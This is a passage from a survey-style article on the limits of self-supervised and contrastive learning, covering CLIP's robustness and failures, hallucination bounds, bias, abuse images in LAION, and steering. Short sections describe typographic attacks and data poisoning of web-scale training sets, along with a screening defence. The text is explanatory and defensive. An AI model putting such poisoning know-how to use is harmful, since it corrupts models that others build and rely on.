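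Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that any two or more independent, continuously varying factors can be blended in infinitely many ways so that each new number depends on every original factor, yet the new numbers have exactly the same distribution as the originals.

The construction first rescales each factor so that its values follow a standard bell curve. Several independent bell curves form a round cloud, which looks the same from every side. Rotating this cloud mixes all the factors but leaves the distribution unchanged. The last step undoes the rescaling. For any program that generates images from the original factors, a second program can start from the mixed factors and reverse the rotation before generating images. The two programs produce identical collections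 of images, so nobody could tell from the images which one made them.

The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random starting values and training settings had more effect than the choice of method on how well the models separated the factors, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

The theorem does not rule out disentangling factors with assumptions about the images or the network, or with a small amount of supervision. In a follow-up, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello and colleagues found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset were enough to choose a good model. Pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others also help, and shifting an image's colours creates such a pair.

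### The same loss can hide a useless encoder

Proofs about contrastive learning usually assume that augmented views of different photos overlap, which links a photo of one dog to a photo of another. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens to their guarantees without this overlap.

An encoder could reach the lowest possible loss while placing all dogs on one side of the sphere of representations and all lorries on the other. If we then shuffled the photos' positions, moving all views of each photo together, the loss would not change, but a linear classifier on top would do no better than guessing.

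Any guarantee that depends only on the augmentations and the value of the loss must hold for both encoders. Since the worse encoder provides no benefit, such a guarantee cannot ensure any.

Real networks don't easily find the shuffled solution, because they tend to respond similarly to similar pictures. Theorists call such a tendency an inductive bias. Saunshi and colleagues proved that for linear encoders, taking this bias into account yields guarantees under weaker conditions. In their experiments on images and text, different networks and training algorithms reached the same contrastive loss with the same augmentations but performed very differently on downstream tasks. HaoChen and colleagues had already included a limit on the network in their proof. Some such limit is necessary when there is little overlap, because an unrestricted network could learn the shuffled solution.

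People also choose an architecture's biases, though less deliberately than they choose augmentations. The engineers who cut pictures into square patches mostly wanted accuracy and speed.

### Easy features crowd out harder ones

Feature suppression can leave a representation with only colour or only shape, even when it has plenty of room for both. A contrastive loss rewards an encoder for telling the photos in a batch apart, and once a few easy features do that, learning more features lowers the loss only slightly.

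In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2021) added a random number to each image as extra channels, like additional colours, and gave both views of a photo the same number. An encoder could then match the views from the number alone. A number only a few bits long was enough to damage what the encoder learned about the picture, and a longer one could stop it learning about the picture altogether.

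Twenty random bits give about a million possible numbers, so in a batch of 4,096 photos only about one in 256 shares its number with another. A model can therefore nearly solve the task using the number alone. Chen and colleagues also found that a dominant object in an image can suppress the learning of smaller ones.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?* that, under idealised conditions, some encoders that minimise the contrastive loss keep a given feature, while others that minimise it equally well discard the feature. Making the negative examples harder to distinguish from the correct match changes what an encoder learns, but they found that it often improved some features at the expense of others.

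Their remedy adjusts the similarities during training so that the features the encoder already relies on become less useful. In effect, it lowers the true partner's similarity by a small amount ε and raises every wrong partner's by the same amount. If the true partner scores 0.30 and a wrong one 0.20, an ε of 0.05 makes both scores 0.25, and the encoder has to find another feature that separates them. Encoders trained this way learned a broader set of features, but the method can't guarantee that they will learn any particular one.

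SimCLR's colour shifts are an older defence of the same kind, since they stop an encoder from matching crops by colour alone. Very detailed captions can also cause suppression because, as Cao and colleagues noted, one detail may be enough to identify the photo.

More photos alone don't stop an encoder from relying on the easy feature, because every new photo has it too. Larger batches make the task harder, but each doubling adds only one bit to what the encoder must distinguish. Labels can prevent this reliance, because reading a random number doesn't help a classifier name the object.

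### Text shows what people write

A language model trains on sentences that are not labelled true or false, so it learns how likely people are to write each one. A popular misconception can therefore get a higher probability than an obscure fact. Readers' corrections do not completely solve the problem, because they are also unlabelled text, and some are mistaken.

E. M. Gold showed in 1967 that a learner who sees only valid sentences from an unknown language cannot, in general, work out which language it is. However many valid sentences the learner sees, they could all belong to a larger language, which only an example of an invalid sentence could rule out. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, cite a more hopeful 2024 proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that a learner can still end up producing new valid sentences without ever identifying the language. But for broad classes of languages,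 any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid sentences or miss part of the valid range.

A model that must produce many different statements risks producing false ones. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

### A lower bound on errors

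Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that errors of this sort follow from ordinary pretraining even if the training text contains no mistakes. They compare writing statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements to be judged are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and the rest are errors drawn at random from all the plausible ones.

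Any base model (one that has only been through pretraining) can take this test. It answers "valid" for each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The result is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model makes an error when generating text, err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single point. It is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's text and in real text.

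The proof handles the two kinds of test mistake separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, while the test gives it a weight of 1/(2|E|), so each such mistake adds at least twice its weight to the generation errors. If the model rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all the rejected valid statements together have a probability of at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model puts about as much probability below the 1/|E| threshold as real text does, and any of that probability beyond |V|/|E| must fall on errors.

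Suppose the only possible statements each give one of 365 dates as a person's birthday, and the true date never appeared in the training text. A model with no other clue gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is close to the model's real error rate of 364/365.

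The bound depends on three assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. This is unrealistic, but mistakes in the text would normally add to the model's own.
- There are far more ways to be wrong than right. This holds for birthdays but fails for true-or-false questions, where |V|/|E| is about 1 and the bound says nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.
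- The model is calibrated, so δ is small. Pretraining tends to ensure this, because if δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would lower the training loss.

The researchers support the third assumption with measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

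### Facts that appear only once

When facts follow no pattern, the difficulty of the test depends on how often each fact appears. An earlier version of the bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), used an estimate going back to Alan Turing that the probability of the next item being new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

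Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in Nature, state this as

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with 99% probability, where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The correction for finite data is large at first. With a million examples it is about 12 percentage points, so a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With a billion examples it falls to about half a point, and the guarantee rises to about 19%.

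Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, which fits the formula, because the training text repeats them many times. Invented book and article references fit it less well, because most publications appear in several places, so the formula predicts few errors, yet references have been a prominent source of them. Kalai and colleagues reply that the formula gives only a minimum, and suggest that neural networks are worse than a database at storing titles. Networks can fail for such reasons even when the information is in the text. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two makes the same prediction after "completely out of" whether the correct ending is "her mind" or "his mind", so it gets at least half of such cases wrong.

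### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues disagree with several researchers and journalists who have concluded that language models will always hallucinate, and their own formula shows how a model can avoid it. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, because real text doesn't consist of "I don't know". Its δ is so large that the bound falls to zero. A less trivial example is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which could answer what it covers and decline the rest. The theorem therefore applies to base models, and later training can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

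Das and Srivastava question whether calibration is the real cause of hallucination. They use the 2023 version of the theory, in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The theory also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, and that facts are rare among them.

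Under these assumptions, they prove that calibration is unnecessary. If at most K of the |U| unseen statements are facts, any particular new statement is a fact with probability at most K/|U|. If that ratio is one in a thousand, a model that can say anything new can also say something false, with probability at least 99.9%. Making many different guesses doesn't help, because nearly all of them are wrong, and neither does always making the same guess, because the model has no basis for choosing it. More training text doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still says new things.

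The result's weak point is its assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but it excludes most of what makes language models useful. A model that has read that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France has good grounds for saying that the Eiffel Tower is in France, even if it never saw that sentence. Das and Srivastava show that a weaker version of the result holds if some unseen statements are more likely than others by a limited factor. Their experiment can't settle how much this matters for modern systems, because it used simple word-counting models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. In those models, the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that people and other models judged implausible as reviews.

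The newer bound of Kalai and colleagues avoids part of this criticism, since it lets the researcher define the errors and allows for learnable patterns such as spelling. But it still treats every error as equally bad, and it doesn't cover questions whose right answer depends on something the user left unsaid. Both theories imply that a remedy must come from feedback. Das and Srivastava attribute hallucination to saying new things without feedback on their meaning, and suggest that a model given such feedback could make fewer errors while still saying new things.

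## Where do models trained on web data without labels fail?

Researchers test how often CLIP makes mistakes on actual photos by building test sets that each target one suspected weakness, since theorems about arbitrary data can't predict this. The results are poor for rare things, word order and negation. But on pictures that differ from the usual benchmark photos, models trained on web data have done far better than networks trained on labels.

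### Altered versions of ImageNet

Several test sets use ImageNet's categories with different pictures. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photos. ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles against random backgrounds, ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-A consists of photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

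The table compares a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels with two zero-shot models, CLIP and an open model trained with CLIP's method on about 2 billion pairs. The figures for the ResNet and CLIP come from Radford and colleagues, and those for the open model come from LAION's *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP*.

| Test set | ResNet-101, trained on labels | CLIP, zero-shot | Open CLIP model, zero-shot |
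|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 69.3% |

The ResNet and CLIP are equally accurate on ImageNet, but on ImageNetV2 the ResNet drops 12 points and CLIP only 6. On drawings, CLIP leads by 35 points. CLIP's lead in the last row is inflated, because the photos in ImageNet-A were chosen for having fooled a network very similar to the ResNet.

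CLIP's advantage depends partly on not being trained on ImageNet's labels. When OpenAI used those labels to fit a linear classifier to CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven altered test sets did not improve. OpenAI compares a network trained for one benchmark to a student who has studied only past exam papers.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. They list five candidates: the size of the training set, its variety, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Their measure allows for the fact that any network that improves on ImageNet tends to improve on the altered sets as well:

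ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the altered set, and β is a curve fitted to the accuracies of ordinary ImageNet-trained networks. If such networks typically get 64% on ImageNetV2 when they get 76% on ImageNet, a model that gets 76% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2 has an "effective robustness" of 6 percentage points.

To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photos. They trained one network on the photos and this text with CLIP's loss, and another with the same image architecture on the photos and their labels. On shifted test data, the caption-trained models were about as accurate as ordinary ImageNet networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the text had added no effective robustness. The researchers then trained an encoder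 with SimCLR, which uses no text, on a more varied set of 15 million Flickr photos. They fine-tuned it on labels that a program had made by searching the captions for category names, and it came close to CLIP's performance. Earlier work had already ruled out dataset size as the source of CLIP's robustness, since training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

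They conclude that the variety of the images accounts for nearly all of the gain. Captions help indirectly, because they make it possible to train on varied images that nobody could have labelled consistently. But the experiments used weak models. The best one trained on the recovered captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and text might matter more in more accurate models. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

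### Rare concepts

Training on varied web data helps less with things that rarely appear on the web. CLIP reads printed words quite well but classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. Radford and colleagues found that a simple classifier on the raw pixels did better, and that CLIP's training data contained almost no images resembling these digits. They took this as a sign that CLIP trains on so much data that little is unfamiliar, but that it hasn't solved the problem of handling data that is.

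In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how accuracy depends on the number of training examples. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly category names and nouns from captions. For each concept, they counted the training image-caption pairs in which the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model also detected the concept in the image. They compared these counts with the accuracy of 10 CLIP models and the output quality of 24 image generators.

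Accuracy rose linearly as the number of examples grew exponentially. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples added 10 points, for instance, the next 10 points would take 10,000 examples and the 10 after that 100,000. The pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million, and when they used models trained only on generated pictures and captions.

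More than two thirds of the concepts hardly ever occurred in the training data. Changing the source helps little, because concept frequencies were strongly correlated (0.63 to 0.97) across four collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. The researchers built a test set, "Let It Wag!", from 130,000 hand-checked photos of the 290 rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

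Frequency may not explain all of this gap. Many rare concepts are species that only a specialist can tell apart, and they would be hard to recognise with any number of photos. Supervised learning normally has diminishing returns too, but whoever builds a labelled dataset can choose to collect as many photos of wormsnakes as of dogs, while a web crawl reflects what people post.

Bigger models and better balancing have both reduced the problem. Among the larger CLIP models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was closing. Balancing DINOv3's images helped most with species and landmarks. Neither remedy can do much for concepts that appear on the web only a few dozen times.

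### Word order and negation

During training, CLIP has to match a photo captioned "the horse is eating the grass" to that caption in a batch with 32,767 captions from other photos. Few of the others mention both a horse and grass, so CLIP can identify the right caption from its words without using their order. Order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption with the same words rearranged, such as "the grass is eating the horse", and such captions are rare on the web.

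Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested vision-language models on ARO (attribution, relation and order), a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. In the relation test, a model sees a photo and has to choose between "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". In the attribution test, the wrong caption swaps the descriptions of two objects, as in "the open cat and the crouched door". In the order tests, the model has to pick out a caption from COCO or Flickr among four scrambled versions of it.

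NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO to make it sensitive to word order. Each training batch included a wrong version of every caption, with two of its parts swapped, and photos that closely resembled those already in the batch. A text encoder that ignores word order gives the true caption and its swapped version the same similarity to the photo, so the true one can't get a probability above one half. The loss for that photo therefore can't fall below about 0.69 unless the encoder learns word order.

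| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Order, COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Order, Flickr captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

The fine-tuned model kept most of its performance on ordinary classification and matching. Other image-text models from 2022 had the same weakness to different degrees. BLIP, which also learns to write captions, scored 88% on attributes but 56% on relations that involve verbs. It gave a probability of 81% to a caption that had the grass eating the horse.

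The standard tests did not reveal these failures because the tests resemble the training task. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in COCO, or cut each photo into nine pieces and rearranged them, most models still matched photos with captions almost as well.

A model can reject many of ARO's wrong captions without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that "the grass is eating the horse" is absurd whatever the image shows, and reports that text-only models beat the best image-text models on benchmarks of this type. When the wrong captions were fluent and plausible, remedies like NegCLIP helped less than their first results had suggested. NegCLIP had also trained on swaps much like those in ARO. The flaw casts less doubt on the original finding about CLIP than on NegCLIP's gains, since CLIP did badly even with many easy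 captions in the test.

Negation is difficult for a related reason. Captions describe what a photo contains, so almost none mention an absent dog. An encoder can therefore represent "a beach with no dogs" much like "a beach with dogs" and still have a training loss close to the best possible. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues tested models on 79,000 examples from photos, videos and medical images, and many did no better than chance. This would matter to anyone searching X-rays by their reports, which often include phrases like "no sign of pneumonia". Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of artificial captions containing negations raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 28% and the success rate of searches with negated queries by 10%.

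Web captions rarely make even distinctions that need only one extra word. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCLIP*, counted examples in 10 million captions from DataComp. The words "man" and "newspaper" occurred together in 333 captions, but only 6 of those also contained a word showing whether the man was real or a statue. "Bear" and "river" occurred together in 219, and only 2 of those had a word for inside or outside the river. To teach the difference between a real man and a statue directly, a contrastive loss needs captions of both kinds in one batch. At 6 in 10 million, about one in 50 batches of CLIP's size would contain a caption that makes this distinction, and about one in 5,000 would contain two.

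The fix needs no extra annotation. A small linear layer on top of the image encoder learns to predict which words occur in the caption, with more weight on rare words, so the word "statue" affects training regardless of what else is in the batch. The layer adds 0.077% to the computation. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 66.1% to 70.1% with 512 million training examples, but only from 79.0% to 80.0% with 12.8 billion. Because the layer predicts words without their order, this method can't teach a model who is eating whom.

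### Matching words to parts of a picture

Current encoders are also weak at finding the region of a picture that a word refers to. When Cao and colleagues tested how well models match image patches to text, the largest models often did worse than smaller ones. The largest version of Google's TIPS, the predecessor of TIPSv2, reached an average overlap of 2.6% on ADE20K, while a smaller model trained to imitate it reached 20.8%.

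To explain this, they trained students of the same size as their teacher. A student that had three quarters of its patches hidden scored 5.9%, and one that saw every patch scored 20.0%. A student that saw every patch but started from the teacher's parameters instead of random ones scored 2.4%. To score well, a student has to learn from the visible patches and apparently has to start from random parameters. This finding led to TIPSv2's patch loss, iBOT++, which raised the largest TIPS model from 3.5% to 17.6%.

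An overlap of 17.6% is still low. In the TIPSv2 experiments, a linear layer trained on region labels reached about twice the overlap that category names did when applied to the patch features. Much of the information is therefore in the image encoder, but using category names doesn't extract it.

### When writing overrides the picture

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with a probability of 99.7%. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues call this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The likely cause is that captions for photos of things like shop fronts and book covers often repeat the words in the picture, so reading those words helped CLIP match images to captions during training. A network trained on ImageNet is much less vulnerable to these attacks, but it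 also can't read shop signs.

Stopping a model from being misled by text in photos also tends to remove its ability to read. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) located the parts of CLIP's image encoder that pass on written words and switched them off. Accuracy rose by up to about 20 points on photos with misleading text and fell by less than one point on ordinary photos. The change is useful for sorting medical images, but not for reading receipts, where the model needs the text.

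Image-only encoders may be developing the same problem. Large DINOv3 models place a photo with a category's name printed on it closer to real photos of that category, but the study that found this did not test whether the printed word can change a classifier's answer.

### Shortcuts in the features

Around 1900, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the questioner's posture. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answer for a wrong reason. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, looked for such cases in encoders trained without labels. Their method shows which parts of two images make the encoder rate them as similar.

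One classifier used features from a version of CLIP adapted to medical images to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources. Its overall accuracy looked good, but it raised far more false alarms on one source than on the other. Maps of the image regions the encoder compared showed that it was using the writing on the X-rays as well as the lungs. If most of the training X-rays with writing come from a hospital that treats the sickest patients, a classifier trained on these features can learn to treat writing as a sign of disease.

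Another case came from factory inspection, where a model learns what normal parts look like and flags anything else. Some models relied on very fine pixel detail, much of it noise. When a different resizing program smoothed that detail away, the models missed many more defects.

Supervised networks also take shortcuts, and those trained on ImageNet rely heavily on surface texture. But a shortcut in a pretrained encoder affects everyone who builds on it, whereas one in a supervised classifier affects a single task. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to built-in tendencies of the learning method, which favour some features whether or not they matter to the user. The contrastive models that learned to match a number hidden in each image instead of the image's content are an extreme example.

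One way to stop a model from relying on a shortcut is to remove the features responsible before training the final classifier. But someone first has to discover the shortcut, and that usually requires labels identifying the hospital or machine each image came from.

### Social bias

Captions also record the associations people make. OpenAI tested CLIP on FairFace, a collection of portraits balanced by race, gender and age. The researchers gave the model the dataset's race categories along with offensive ones such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put 32.3% of the portraits of people aged 20 or under into an offensive category. When the researchers added the category "child", the share fell to 8.7%, with no change to the model.

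CLIP labels a photo by choosing the closest match from a list of names, so if no name on the list fits a child's face, it still chooses a wrong one, and whoever wrote the list shares responsibility for the result. But the list doesn't explain all of the errors. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP put about 14% of the photos of Black people into non-human categories, compared with less than 8% for every other group. It also put 16.5% of the photos of men and 9.8% of the photos of women into crime-related categories.

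Labelled data has a similar problem. The full ImageNet collection had 2,832 categories of people, and members of its own team later judged 1,593 of them unsafe, mostly because the words were offensive. The team could delete those categories, but in a collection of captions the associations are spread over millions of sentences, and removing the slurs doesn't remove the pattern of which people appear beside which words.

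The weakness with word order can make bias worse. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite an image generator that, when asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, drew a leader without a disability and a disabled person in the audience. It drew "a blonde woman leading a meeting" correctly. A model that fails to match descriptions to the right people may default to the more common arrangement.

### Illegal and planted content

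Several people looked at every candidate photo for ImageNet, but LAION-5B, with five billion images, is too large to check by hand. LAION used automatic classifiers to flag unsafe pictures. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection still contained links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel's team found more than 3,000 suspected entries, and child-protection specialists confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the collection at once.

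In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset's links with lists of known abuse material from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, among others. Such lists only include images that somebody has already reported. The new release also doesn't affect copies people downloaded before the withdrawal, or models already trained on them.

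In data poisoning, an attacker publishes altered examples, hoping that a developer will collect them and train a model that misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Gupta and Passerone warn that LAION, DataComp and DINOv2 all draw on large amounts of unchecked material from anonymous sources. Some attacks change only the image and leave its text accurate, so they are hard to catch by checking whether the image and text match.

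One proposed defence against poisoned images is to screen data before training. The detector uses features from ImageBind, a pretrained encoder, to train a conventional classifier to separate clean images from poisoned ones. In tests of 20 versions on 176,200 images with three kinds of attack, those built on a support vector machine did best. Developers can add a new detector for each new kind of attack, so the protection depends on knowing the attack. Labelled datasets can also contain poisoned images, but far fewer strangers contribute to them.

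### Do chatbots inherit these faults?

When a chatbot misreads a picture, the error could come from the image encoder or the language model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report that visual perception accounts for 73% of the remaining wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

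The figure alone doesn't show that the encoder is at fault. It is a share of a small number of errors, since the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. It also depends on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd. A benchmark made this way contains many questions of the kinds those models were worst at in mid-2026.

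A model can also get a question about a picture wrong for reasons other than perception. To answer the question about the mugs, a model has to decide which mugs are at the front, notice the steam and count, and it could lose its place while counting. When the scoring accepted any success in several tries, the five best models solved every group of related questions, so the necessary detail probably reached the language model at least some of the time, though lucky guesses could produce the same result. However, extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, as one would expect if the models had failed to perceive the detail in the first place. The companies that make these systems publish little about how they train their image encoders, so outsiders can't tell which ones learned from captions, labels or both.

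Two studies looked inside open models to find out whether chatbots inherit visual failures from their image encoders, and they reached different answers. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of photos that CLIP represented almost identically but DINOv2 kept well apart. They wrote questions about the visible differences, such as which way an animal faces. People answered both questions in a pair correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 38.7% for GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Chatbots built on CLIP tended to fail on the kinds of detail that CLIP itself missed. This is good evidence that they inherited CLIP's failures, though the pairs were chosen because CLIP had trouble with them.

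Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compared chatbots with their own encoders on tasks such as judging depth and finding the same point in two photos. Reading the answer directly from the encoder's features worked much better than asking the chatbot, which often did little better than chance. They concluded that the language model failed to use information it had received. A better encoder would not have helped much on these tasks.

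Newer benchmarks give a mixed picture of how much these failures persist. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short questions in seven categories, from reading text to following a moving object. People answer them easily, but current models show consistent weaknesses. Its designers checked the questions for ambiguity and confirmed that each picture contained the evidence needed, so that errors would come more from perception than from misunderstanding the question. They note that scores on many other benchmarks mix perception with language, knowledge and reasoning.

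*FlowBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra outscored people on photos of real scenes. It was right 94.2% of the time on spatial questions, such as which of several objects is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects lie near another, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. Some human errors came from failing to imagine that something in the scene had moved, rather than from poor eyesight. On simulated scenes, people did better than every model that had not received the benchmark's special training.

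## How are such models steered, and how many labels does that take?

A doctor may want to know whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, while a technician may want to know whether the patient stood straight. An encoder trained on unlabelled X-rays gives both the same list of numbers. Controllability is the ability to choose which task a model performs or how it behaves, and pretraining alone provides little of it.

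An image-only encoder takes only a picture as input, so the user can't give it a request. The user can only work with its output, for example by training a classifier on it. That training requires labels, because the picture alone doesn't determine which question the classifier should answer.

A base language model treats a request as the opening of a document and continues it. Given "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", it may write five ideas, or it may add more requests of the same kind, as a web page of writing exercises would. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

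### What a prompt is worth in labels

CLIP's users can describe a task in words, which works about as well as providing four labelled photos per category on average, and 16 per category on ImageNet. Across ImageNet's 1,000 categories, that saves 16,000 labels, which would cost about 3,000 dollars at ImageNet's 19 cents per photo.

Prompting should save the most where only specialists can label the data, but CLIP's prompts are weak there. They did badly at finding tumours in lymph-node tissue and classifying satellite images. They also did badly at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car. Prompts came within about three points of a classifier trained on all the labels on only five datasets, and both methods scored above 90% on those five. Prompts seem to work best when the features already separate the categories cleanly.

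OpenAI tried to combine prompts with a few labels by training a classifier on labelled photos, with a penalty for moving away from the classifier the prompts had produced. Tuning often led to a penalty so strong that the labels had no effect.

Better wording helps, but finding it can also take labels. *DINOv2 Meets Text* notes that ADE20K, the dataset of outlined scenes, uses "building" almost only for façades, and "person" where captions usually have "people". For each category, the researchers averaged the representations of all the patches inside its hand-drawn outlines and replaced the official name with the word closest to that average. This raised region overlap by 2.1 points without changing the model.

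### Attaching words to a finished image encoder

An image encoder trained without text can be made to work with text prompts afterwards. In *LiT*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) froze a trained image encoder and trained only a text encoder, using CLIP's matching loss. The text encoder learns to give each caption a representation close to the one its photo already has.

To test whether the image encoder had to be frozen, the team trained three versions on 4 billion image-caption pairs from the web. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 50.6% when both encoders started from random values, 57.2% when the image encoder was pretrained and kept training, and 70.1% when it was pretrained and frozen. The proposed explanation is that web captions are good for linking words to things but too noisy to produce the best image features, so the two tasks are better done separately.

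Their largest model reached 85.2%, nine points above CLIP. A version trained on only 300 million pairs reached 81.7%, while CLIP needed 12.8 billion, counting repeats, to reach 76.2%. The method did not reduce the need for labels, because the image encoder behind the 85.2% was trained on JFT-3B, a larger relative of Google's JFT-300M, with labels from a fixed list of categories. The best model built from public data, which reached 75.7%, started from an encoder trained on the labels of the full ImageNet collection.

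*DINOv2 Meets Text* tests how well this works with encoders trained on images alone. The table compares four of these encoders, kept frozen, with a CLIP model trained from scratch on the same pairs for the same number of steps.

| Image encoder | Zero-shot ImageNet | Caption to photo, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, from scratch | 73.0% | 38.0% |
| Masked autoencoder, frozen | 52.3% | 13.6% |
| Image JEPA, frozen | 67.7% | 20.1% |
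| DINO, frozen | 71.3% | 26.5% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 78.8% | 30.2% |

The encoders differ in size, so small gaps in their results mean little. The masked autoencoder comes last, which is consistent with its weakness on linear probes, since a set of prompts acts as a linear classifier. Every frozen encoder also trails CLIP at finding the photo that fits a caption, probably because a frozen encoder can't learn to represent things that captions mention but its own training ignored.

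dino.txt keeps DINOv2 frozen and adds two small trainable layers on top, which raised the caption-to-photo score from 35.1% to 42.1%. It also matches each caption against both the photo's summary representation and the average of its patches, which makes it possible to name regions from words. The final model scored 81.4% on ImageNet after 19 hours on 128 graphics processors, not counting the training of DINOv2 itself. CLIP needed 110 hours on the same data to reach 79.0%.

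Naming regions remains hard. Even when the researchers gave it perfect outlines, dino.txt reached only 38.9% overlap on ADE20K. The remaining errors, such as calling a bathroom wall "shower", come from the link between patches and words.

Siméoni and colleagues applied the same recipe to DINOv3 and improved on the DINOv2 version in every test. Later systems build on the result. *dinov3.seg* (2026) adds networks to outline any object the user names. *TDDN* (2026) freezes a ready-made text encoder as well, so only about 80 million parameters between the two encoders need training, which takes roughly 15 hours.

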